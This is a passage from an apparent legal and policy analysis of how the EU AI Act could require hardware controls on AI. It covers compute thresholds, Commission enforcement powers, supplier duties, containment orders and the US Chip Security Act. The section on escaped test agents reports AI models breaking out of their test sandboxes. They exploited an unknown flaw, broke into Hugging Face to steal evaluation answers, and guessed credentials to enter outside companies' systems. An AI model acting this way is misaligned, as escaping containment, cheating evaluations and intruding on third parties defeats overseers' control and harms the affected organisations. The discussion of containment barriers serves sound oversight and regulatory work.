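An architecture-based estimate does not need any information about the chips. For the most common type of language model, engineers allow about six operations per parameter for each token, the short piece of text that a model processes as a unit. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

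6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

A provider can use one method to check the other, and so can a regulator that knows the size of the model and its training data.

The permitted error of 30% corresponds to almost nine days of the 29-day run, but it can change a model's classification only near the threshold. If a company reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold of 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a 30% error would not change the classification.

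### What a compute meter would add

A tamper-resistant meter would make the Commission less dependent on what developers report. It could reveal a false figure or an undisclosed training run. Ansari also warns that developers could avoid compute thresholds by splitting training between providers or by training one model on another's outputs (distillation).

But the legal figure differs from a reading from a chip. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A provider may have done this work on several clusters over many months, and produced the synthetic data with an existing model that was also serving customers. Software can help separate these kinds of work. In the research that Ansari reviews, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across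 ten model architectures, but researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

A meter also could not distinguish a general-purpose model from a weather model trained with the same amount of computation, so the Commission would still need to see the model or its documentation.

It is also difficult to hide a model's capabilities once it is on sale. If a company claimed to have used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its model matched the best on the market, the Commission could test the model and designate it under Article 52 without proving how much computation the company had used. A meter would be far more useful under a treaty that restricted training itself, because a violator could keep its model secret. It would also help reveal models that companies train only for their own use, but the Act's duties mostly concern models on the market.

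The Commission does not appear to have a general power to demand a meter. These are the provisions that come closest:

| Provision | What it requires or allows | Why it falls short of a meter |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52(1) | Providers that meet the condition must send the information needed to demonstrate it | A company that stays below the threshold has nothing to send |
| Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Providers must document the computation used in training, the training time, and known or estimated energy consumption | Records and calculations are enough |
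| Article 53(3) | Providers must cooperate with the Commission as necessary | The duty assists the Commission's other powers and does not create a new one |
| Article 53(5) | The Commission may specify methods of measurement and calculation | It could standardise the use of existing counters, but hardly require a new device |
| Article 53(6) | The Commission may amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops | It could ask how a provider measured the figure |
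| Article 55(1)(d) | Providers must secure the model and its infrastructure | A meter does not prevent theft |

Annex XI is further evidence against reading the Act as requiring a meter. A provider that does not know how much energy its model consumed may estimate it from the computing resources used. Because legislators accepted an estimate derived from another estimate, they probably did not expect providers to use tamper-resistant instruments.

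Article 53(5) remains the best legal basis for improvement. The Commission could require providers to keep the underlying readings from their chips, cloud invoices, and electricity records for the same period. An auditor could then check whether the three agree. This would not stop a provider that falsified all three, but it would make a false figure harder to defend and would need no new hardware.

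### Compute as a proxy for risk

Critics object that training computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. Distillation can transfer some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one, although the rule on synthetic data counts part of this effort toward the smaller model's training computation. A model can also perform better by spending more computation on each answer, which does not increase its training computation.

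The threshold is also becoming outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate that would increase it a hundredfold in a little over three years. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the training computation of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. He was criticising a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said could burden smaller developers and favour wealthy laboratories.

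The chairs who led the drafting of the code's security chapter have made a similar criticism of the EU threshold. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the threshold may soon no longer single out the most advanced models, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years.

The usual reply is that compute is a first filter whose mistakes regulators can correct. The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers a criterion that includes it the most suitable approach at present. The Commission is defending the lower 10^23 criterion there, but its reasoning also fits the higher one. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which providers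 can estimate fairly easily, even before training, when there are no capabilities to test. Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

This reply justifies using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not building the threshold into hardware. A filter only needs to be accurate to within about an order of magnitude, and company records are usually that accurate. Even measuring compute perfectly would not make it a better measure of danger.

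The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the Act as amended in July 2026, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by December. In 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans for the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

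One proposal that Ansari cites would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and add a periodic review. The 10,000 chips in the example would then need 289 days to reach it. Fewer companies would also have a hardware security duty, because a provider whose model fell below the new threshold would no longer have to comply with Article 55(1)(d), unless the Commission designated the model or it qualified through its capabilities.

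## Orders to individual companies

Article 55 and the code of practice let a developer choose how to protect and contain its models. The Commission can narrow that choice for one company, either by requesting specific measures or by making the company's own promises binding. National authorities have comparable powers over high-risk systems. A company could therefore have to install a hardware control that no general rule mentions. No such order appears to have been made public by early December 2026, but a case that could lead to one is under way.

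### The escaped test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, two models used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a model had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Gemini model found information online, guessed credentials and got into the systems of three real companies.

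The Commission has confirmed only the early steps of its response. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

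The rest comes from press reports. In August, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had first supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office considered this insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has not announced any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act.

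### From an information request to an order

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are in Articles 91 to 94, and the AI Office exercises them. The Digital Omnibus left the wording of these articles unchanged.

Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For example, it could ask whether a company's test servers are physically connected to the internet, or who can cut their power. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission cannot use such a request to require the company to change anything.

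Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, either to assess compliance when it has too little information or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt an investigation by sending a "qualified alert". The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, but no alert appears to be public.

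*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, describes the access that evaluators can demand. This access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at every level available to the provider's employees. The provider must ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logs of the evaluators' activity.

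Under these rules, a company could breach an access decision by using a protected log that nobody can pause or a trusted execution environment that it cannot open to evaluators. Both controls therefore need to be designed to admit evaluators but not intruders.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures. The provider can offer commitments during this dialogue.

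Article 93 then lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

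The compliance power does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on security and systemic risk, so the Commission cannot directly order a company to fit a certain device to meet its cybersecurity duty. It must first evaluate the model and then request mitigation measures. It could also fine the company for breaching Article 55, but a fine would not require a particular remedy.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with a "request", although the word sounds voluntary. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts the first claim. The claim about fines is closer to the truth in practice, because the Commission cannot itself switch off a model that runs on servers abroad.

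The Implementing Regulation adds a faster route for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures without an evaluation, after a preliminary finding of an infringement, including one of Article 55. But the Act only lets the Commission adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations, and arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A company could argue that a power to keep a model off the market goes beyond such arrangements and that only legislators could create it. That argument is strong enough that ordering an expensive emergency retrofit would be a risky first use of the power.

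### Whether a mitigation measure can name a device

The Act is better read as letting the Commission name a hardware control as a mitigation measure. It does not define "mitigation measures", but the ordinary meaning includes equipment as well as software and procedures. A company might argue that the Commission can only ask it to reduce the risk and must leave the method open. However, Article 93(3) uses the same phrase for the commitments a company can offer, and those commitments would be useless if they were not specific.

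The words "necessary and appropriate" limit what an order can name. If a software barrier would reduce the risk as well as hardware would, an order that permits only hardware is hard to justify as necessary. A careful order would name the device and add "or an equivalent", and the company would then have to prove that any alternative is equivalent.

The Commission would need evidence on several points before it made such a request:

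1. An evaluation under Article 92 must have taken place. A company's own disclosure is not enough, however alarming.
2. The evaluation must support a concern about systemic risk. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commission statement that lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, so the escapes are the right type. But the risk must also exist at Union level, and a break-in at one platform might not show that.
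3. The risk must remain under the company's current safeguards. OpenAI could say that it has since closed the hole its models used.
4. The device must address the risk that the evaluators found, and less restrictive measures must be inadequate.

Testing can rarely prove that a software barrier is adequate. If evaluators try 200 times to make a model escape, a barrier that fails once in every 67 attempts on average still has about a 5% chance of stopping every attempt.

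A physical gap is easier to verify, because an inspector can see that a cable is missing. The inspector must also look for wireless links, maintenance ports and the separate network that administrators use to manage the servers, but the number of possible connections is limited.

### Why a company's own offer is easier

The Commission can avoid most of this work if the company proposes the control. Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer mitigation measures during the structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The article does not require an evaluation first, and the Commission does not have to prove that the control is the only adequate means, since the company has chosen it.

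A developer has good reasons to make such an offer. It knows its own data centres, so it can propose a control it can build on time. It may also avoid a finding of infringement, and the Commission must take commitments into account when setting a fine. If a company already keeps its test servers off the internet, a binding promise to continue would add little burden.

Commitments under the AI Act can probably go further than orders, because the Court of Justice has allowed this under a similar procedure in EU competition law. In Alrosa (C-441/07 P, 2010), it held that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may exceed what the Commission could impose. But commitments cannot override other companies' rights. In Groupe Canal+ (C-132/19 P, 2020), the Court annulled a decision that made a film studio's commitments binding, because it interfered too much with a broadcaster's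 contractual rights. So a developer can commit to using only servers with a physical cut-off, but it cannot commit its cloud supplier to installing one.

The penalty for breaking a commitment about a model is unclear. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but a commitment is offered by the company. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission reopen the proceedings, after which it could fine the company for the original infringement if it can prove one. If the Commission made the commitment binding without establishing an infringement, it would have to start gathering evidence years later.

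### Fines and judicial review

The European Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of turnover if it finds that they acted intentionally or negligently, according to its *Article 101* page. It first sends the provider preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

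The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it. It has less control over an order to install a device, which it can annul but not replace with a better one. A company has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision, and a "request" that carries a fine should count as a decision. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. Suspension matters for hardware orders because a company that has already rebuilt a data centre gains little from winning two years later.

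### Orders about AI systems

A national market surveillance authority usually oversees high-risk systems such as the pump controller. Under Article 79, it must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaches the Act, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days to do so, or less if a product law sets a shorter period.

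That deadline is too short to redesign a product. The pump company could perhaps wire a relay into one station in three weeks, but not into thousands. Article 79(4) requires the company to correct every affected system on the Union market, so in practice it would have to take the controllers out of service until it had fixed the stop. The authority would not need to name the relay, because the company would want the quickest lawful way back to the market.

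Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The authority must require "all appropriate measures" to remove that risk. Suppose the pump company had installed an independent software stop that met every requirement, and a main burst anyway because one power surge disabled both computers. The authority could demand a stop that survives such a surge, and a relay might be the only practical option. The Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified. Article 82 can therefore lead to hardware that Articles 9 to 15 did not require, but only after someone has identified a specific danger.

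The amended Article 75, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, gives the AI Office exclusive authority mainly over two categories of system: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. An assistant or agent that OpenAI builds on its own model falls in the first category. Exceptions to that category include critical infrastructure and Annex I products, so the pump controller would stay with the national authority even if the company that built it had also developed the underlying model.

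The Office has more complete powers over these systems than over models. It can inspect premises, order the company to preserve evidence, and impose daily penalties until the company obeys. The maximum daily penalty is best read as 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day, so penalties at the maximum would exceed the cost of a €100 million retrofit after 37 days. Article 75c also explicitly makes breaking a binding commitment an offence, and the Office must publish its decisions.

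However, these powers only enforce duties that already exist. The design requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to a general-purpose agent only if it is a high-risk system, and they are not yet binding. To contain an escaping agent, the Office therefore has to rely mainly on its powers over the model.

| Route | What must come first | What it can require | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
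| Mitigation request to a model provider, Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation and a substantiated concern of systemic risk | Specific measures, probably including a named device | Fine |
| Model provider's commitment, Article 93(3) | An offer during a structured dialogue | Whatever the company offered to address a systemic risk | Reopened case; a direct fine is uncertain |
| AI Office order about a system, Article 75c | A finding of non-compliance | Measures necessary to comply | Fine and daily penalties |
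| National corrective action, Article 79 | A risk and a breach | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Ban from the national market, and fines under national rules |
| National order about a compliant system, Article 82 | A risk despite compliance | Measures that remove the risk | Fines and other enforcement under national rules |

### Whether the Act reaches testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the summer's incidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act until a system or model is on the market or in service. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Scannell told Euronews that legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say such an escape puts an agent into service.

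An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly argued to MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent operating in the real world.

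The Act's test is whether a model was placed on the market, which means supplied for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. An effect on the market is not enough, and nobody supplied the escaped agent to Hugging Face. The comparison with a virus explains why regulators want to act, but the Commission needs a better legal basis, and there are three candidates.

One exception, for testing in real-world conditions, does not cover an agent's accidental escape, even though the escaped agent is operating in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data.

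The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released publicly may fall under the Act. Recital 97 supports this argument because it exempts a provider's own model if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights, which implies that other internal uses can count. A laboratory might therefore be covered if it uses an unreleased model to run its commercial service, but the case is weaker if it is only evaluating the model.

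The most promising basis is Article 55, which also covers risks from a model's development. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If an escaped model later goes on sale in the Union, the Commission can ask how its provider dealt with the escape. If the model was already on sale when it escaped, the exclusion for testing before market placement does not apply. It is unclear whether the models in the OpenAI case were already on sale, since MLex describes them as unreleased while The Next Web says they included Sol, the company's flagship.

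Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable may depend on details such as a release date. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach is "not enough for legal certainty". He added that the Act would need an update if the exclusion covers escapes.

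Under the current wording, Scannell's reading is stronger than the Commission's for models that have never been on the market in any form, but weaker for models that have. An order to install hardware in a laboratory used only for unreleased models would therefore be open to challenge. A voluntary commitment would largely avoid the dispute, because the company would have little reason to contest the Commission's power to accept a control it had offered.

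### What a containment order could say about hardware

No public account of the information requests mentions a particular device. If the Commission did order OpenAI or Anthropic to contain its test agents, it could choose among several levels of detail:

| Possible wording | Does it require hardware? |
|---|---|
| "No model under test may reach an outside system without authorisation." | No. The company chooses the method |
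| "The barrier must not depend on software that the model can alter." | Not necessarily. A firewall on a separate, well-protected machine could comply |
| "Test servers must have no physical or wireless link to an outside network." | Yes, though it removes equipment instead of adding it |
| "Data may enter the test network only through a one-way device." | Yes. It names a type of device |

A one-way device, or data diode, has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no path back. Engineers could send software updates into the test network, but a model inside could not send commands to Hugging Face. Test results would have to leave by another route, such as a drive that staff check and carry out by hand.

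The OpenAI case supports using a barrier independent of the test software. The models reportedly got out through a flaw that the developers did not know about, and patching it would not stop a model from using another unknown flaw. However, the case does not prove that only a data diode would work. The Google incident suggests a different remedy, because that model reportedly found information online and guessed passwords. A physical gap would rule out any test that needs the internet, but a list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model's control, might be enough.

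Other hardware controls would do less to stop an escape. A switch that cuts power to the test servers works only if somebody notices the escape and flips the switch. According to 虎嗅网, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had seen unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. A trusted execution environment does not stop a model from sending traffic out. An escaping agent does not change a chip's compute count or location, so controls that track these would not detect it.

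The most defensible order would therefore require an independent barrier, set a test the barrier must pass, and accept a physical gap or one-way device as sufficient. The company would then have a strong incentive, but no strict duty, to use hardware. If it runs its tests on rented servers, the order would bind only the company, which would have to either persuade the data centre's owner to disconnect the cables or move the tests elsewhere.

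## Chip makers and data centres: who the Act reaches, and what a new law would add

The AI Act's duties fall mostly on companies that develop or use AI, but chip designers, server makers and cloud companies build most of the controls that could go into a data centre. For example, an order to contain test agents binds the developer, even when another company owns the servers.

Suppose a developer in Paris trains a language model with systemic risk on servers rented from a cloud company. The cloud company bought the servers from a server maker, which bought the accelerators from a chip designer in California. A data-centre operator owns the building where the servers are kept. Only the chip designer can build a compute meter into the accelerator, but Article 55 binds only the developer.

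### Testing each company against Article 2(1)

Article 2(1), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, lists who the Act covers, including providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some product manufacturers. Each of these roles depends on an AI system or a general-purpose model, and the list does not mention chips, servers or data centres.

Under the Act, an AI system has to infer from its input how to generate outputs. An accelerator infers nothing until someone loads a model onto it, so selling one does not make the chip designer a provider. A company that ships accelerators into the Union is not an "importer" either, because that definition covers only AI systems. If a chip comes with a trained model, as in a camera sensor that recognises faces, the designer could be the provider of an AI system, but its duties would concern the sensor and not its data-centre chips.

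The Act does not reach a company as a product manufacturer if it sells servers with no AI system on them. Article 2(1)(e) covers manufacturers only when they supply an AI system together with their product and under their own name, as a toy company does when it sells a car with AI-controlled brakes.

The cloud company rents out computing power and its customers decide what to run, so it does not use the Paris developer's model "under its authority", as a deployer would. If it sells another company's AI system through an online marketplace, it may be a distributor of that system. The Act has no equivalent role for a company that only passes on a general-purpose model, because the definitions of importer and distributor cover only AI systems.

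The data-centre operator can have duties too, because the building may contain high-risk AI. Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025) cites recital 55, whose examples of safety components include systems that monitor water pressure or fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An operator is a deployer if it uses such a system and a provider if it develops one. The arguments for an independent cut-off at the pumping station could then apply to the data centre's fire or cooling equipment, but not to the customers' accelerators. Redundancy and backup plans are optional under Article 15(4), although Osborne Clarke's article says the Act mandates them.

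| Company | Controls it could supply | When the Act gives it duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Root of trust, compute meter, operating licence | When it supplies its own AI system or model, or a component of a high-risk system |
| Server maker | Tamper-evident casing, separate supervising processor | When it sells an AI system with the server under its own name, or supplies a component of a high-risk system |
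| Cloud company | Attested servers, usage records, network limits | When it supplies its own AI, distributes another company's system, or provides a service used in a high-risk system |
| Data-centre operator | Power cut-off, locked rooms, cameras | When it develops or uses high-risk AI in the building |
| Model developer | Choice and configuration of available hardware | Whenever it puts a general-purpose model on the Union market |

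### Chip and cloud companies with their own models

A chip company becomes a provider if it puts its own model on the EU market. NVIDIA, for example, develops the Nemotron open models. If one of them posed systemic risk, Article 55 would require NVIDIA to secure that model and the servers that host it. The duty would not extend to the chips NVIDIA sells to other companies. It would also do little to prevent theft, because anyone can already download an open model's weights.

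Google and Amazon design accelerators, run clouds and develop models, so the gap between their legal duties and their ability to meet them is much smaller. If Google wanted to offer the Commission a binding commitment to meter its own training runs, it could add the meter to its own chips without asking a supplier. The Paris developer could not make the same commitment. The Act does not distinguish between the two companies, so a company's business model largely determines which hardware controls an order or commitment could realistically include.

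### What Article 25(4) requires of suppliers

Article 25(4) is the main provision that reaches companies further up the supply chain. It applies to the provider of a high-risk system and to any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated" in that system. They must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Suppliers of free and open-source tools or components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

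If the stadium gate's computer contains a small accelerator, that chip is a component of the gate in the ordinary sense of the word. The Act also defines an AI system as "machine-based", and the gate could not recognise anyone without the chip. The better view is therefore that the chip counts as a component under the Act. Recital 88 gives some support to a narrower reading, because its examples are about training and testing models and integrating them into software, but the recital presents these only as examples.

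The case is harder when the accelerator is in a distant data centre and the gate sends its images to rented servers. The cloud company supplies a service and has to make an agreement with the gate company, but the chip designer sold its product to somebody else and may not know that the gate exists. Article 25(4) does not expressly require a direct sale, but making NVIDIA sign a contract with every company that rents a server to rank job applicants would be unworkable. In practice, the gate company would ask the cloud company for what it needs, and the cloud company would have to obtain it from its own suppliers.

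How much the chip maker must do depends on what the gate company asks for. Suppose it needs secure boot:

- If the chip already supports secure boot but the maker keeps the instructions private, Article 25(4) covers the request, because the gate company needs information.
- If the necessary circuit is in the chip but the maker's firmware leaves it switched off, the words "capabilities" and "technical access" support a duty to make it available.
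- If the chip has no root of trust, the maker would have to design a new one.

Article 25(4) is best read as a duty to support existing functions, and perhaps to unlock them, but not to add new ones. An advocate of hardware controls could argue that "capabilities" covers even the redesign, since the agreement has to enable the provider to "fully comply". This stretches the clause too far, because it requires the parties to specify assistance, and a new chip is a new product. The gate company can also buy a chip that has secure boot.

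Even that duty is hard to enforce. The Act does not set a price for the assistance or provide a solution if negotiations fail. Article 99(4), the main list of breaches that lead to fines, omits Article 25(4). Supplying a component also does not alone make a company an "operator" under the Act. A company that orders 500 chips a year has little bargaining power against a large manufacturer. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms. If the supplier refuses to help, the gate company remains responsible for the security of its gate.

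Article 25(4) also helps only providers of high-risk systems. The Paris developer has a security duty for its general-purpose model but no right to help from the cloud company or the chip designer in meeting it. Most proposals for controls in AI chips concern this kind of model. The Cyber Resilience Act binds chip makers directly, but it covers cybersecurity and does not require them to measure or limit their customers' training.

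### What a direct mandate would have to settle

A new law could address chip makers directly, for example by banning the sale of AI accelerators in the Union without a certified compute meter. Legislators would still have to decide which chips the ban covers, who certifies and controls the meters, and how to deal with old chips and imports.

A performance limit is the obvious way to separate accelerators from ordinary processors, but the law would have to specify how to measure performance, because the same chip performs more operations per second on 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Manufacturers could also design chips to fall just below the limit. If the law applied from 10^15 operations per second, a manufacturer could sell a chip that performs 0.9 × 10^15, and a customer could buy about 11,100 of those instead of 10,000 chips at the limit. The US had this problem after it restricted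 chip exports in 2022. NVIDIA produced the A800, which kept the arithmetic speed of an earlier chip but had slower links to other chips, and the US rewrote its rule the next year. EU legislators would probably have to let the Commission update the limit.

A mandate that covered only chips that companies sell would leave another gap, because a company that designs accelerators for its own data centres may never sell one. The mandate would therefore also have to cover chips that a company puts into service for its own use, including chips it brings in from abroad.

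Before certifying a chip's meter, an evaluator would have to check that it counts operations correctly and that the chip's owner cannot change the result. The EU's existing certification scheme for security chips could provide methods for testing tamper resistance. Accuracy would need a new test, perhaps using training runs whose number of operations the evaluator already knows. The law would also have to set an acceptable margin of error and specify whether a firmware update requires a new certificate. Otherwise a manufacturer could get an accurate meter certified and later install firmware that undercounts.

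Each meter would sign its readings with a key that traces back to a root authority, and whoever controls the root can certify a fake meter. Chip makers control the equivalent keys today, while public authorities control those for tachographs. The law could also divide control by requiring both the manufacturer and a European authority to approve each new certificate.

Who controls the keys would matter even more if the law required chips to have a licence to run. A stolen licensing key could let unauthorised chips operate, while a stolen metering key could only be used to produce false records. Whoever controls the licences could also shut down a data centre by withholding them. Metering is therefore much easier to defend as a first requirement.

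Nobody can add a new circuit to an accelerator that is already in a server. A new law could exempt old chips, require an external device where one works, or set a date after which companies may no longer use old chips for large training runs.

An exemption for chips already sold would quickly matter less in a growing market. Assume the computing capacity sold in the Union doubles every year and always has. The first year's sales under the mandate then equal all earlier sales combined. If nobody retires old chips, half of the total capacity has meters after one year, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three. But the remaining eighth equals the Union's entire capacity on the day the mandate began. A developer that wanted to avoid the meters could try to collect those chips, so the law would at least need to register their owners and track resales.

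Accelerators usually enter the EU inside servers. Customs officers could compare serial numbers with a register of certified chips, but they could not see whether a meter works. Inspectors would have to test a random sample later, in a laboratory or data centre.

Import checks would miss training on chips that stay abroad, so legislators might also require readings from certified chips before a model can be sold in the Union. That duty would fall on model providers, which the Act already covers, but it would be fair only if developers could buy or rent certified chips. The mandate on chip makers would therefore have to take effect before the duty on model providers, and both would have to comply with trade law and respect fundamental rights.

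### The Commission's proposals on chips and the cloud

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed two laws that could have required hardware-level controls on AI chips. The main measures, as the Commission describes them, do not include compute meters, location checks, operating licences or any other compulsory control on chips.

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would replace the EU's 2023 law on semiconductors. It is meant to strengthen European production and prepare for shortages. According to the legislative tracker BILL (2026), its core measures include faster permits, support for strategic projects, supply-chain mapping, and priority orders and common purchasing in a crisis. After a supply alert, the Commission could request information from companies to anticipate shortages, not to learn who is training a large model.

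The nearest link to hardware controls is in public procurement. The Commission plans a cybersecurity risk assessment covering semiconductors that public buyers use in certain critical sectors. The assessment could lead these buyers to prefer chips with stronger protection, but that would fall far short of requiring such protection for all chip sales.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) aims to triple the Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. It would set levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services, with criteria that auditors can check. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the criteria would help public bodies assess whether a service has enough protection from foreign control. To win a public contract, a cloud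 company might use trusted execution environments to show that its staff cannot read a customer's data. The proposal's aims do not include supervising what customers compute.

Both proposals show why the EU might hesitate to require remote control of chips. The Commission estimates that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors, and says the EU depends almost entirely on the US and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. The Commission worries that a decision by a foreign actor could interrupt services, and an operating licence would create that risk if an American company held its keys.

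European manufacturers could not quickly replace foreign suppliers. Chips Act 2.0 envisages a first advanced chip factory in the Union, which could start pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Until then, a mandate would depend on foreign designers and factories.

Parliament and the Council could still add a clause, since they decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* page. But a mandate for on-chip controls would be a major addition to a proposal about industrial supply, and legislators would have to answer all the design questions above while negotiating the rest of the proposal.

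### The US Chip Security Act

The US Congress has come closer to requiring controls on AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, aims to stop people smuggling advanced chips to China. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August gave the Commerce Department one year to require a mechanism that "permits location verification". Each chip would need this mechanism before anyone could export it, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country.

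The later committee text is broader. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and on-site audits also count. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also accepted signals exchanged with landmark servers and certifications from US-based companies that keep secure control of their chips.

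The bill therefore does not expressly require a hardware-level control. If the Commerce Department chose audits, chip makers would not have to change their products. Even if it chose location signals, firmware on existing chips might be enough. The bill also requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so the department could not require one that is still unfinished at that point.

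Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could give companies time to move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. The word allows the Commerce Department to order surprise visits but does not require them. Rehman also criticises the one-year deadline as too long, but it is reasonable for new firmware and would be far too short for a redesigned chip.

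The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. An unofficial log, *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us), records a vote of 42 to 0, but *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported a voice vote. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, shared a report that the Senate version of the defence bill would include the chip bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

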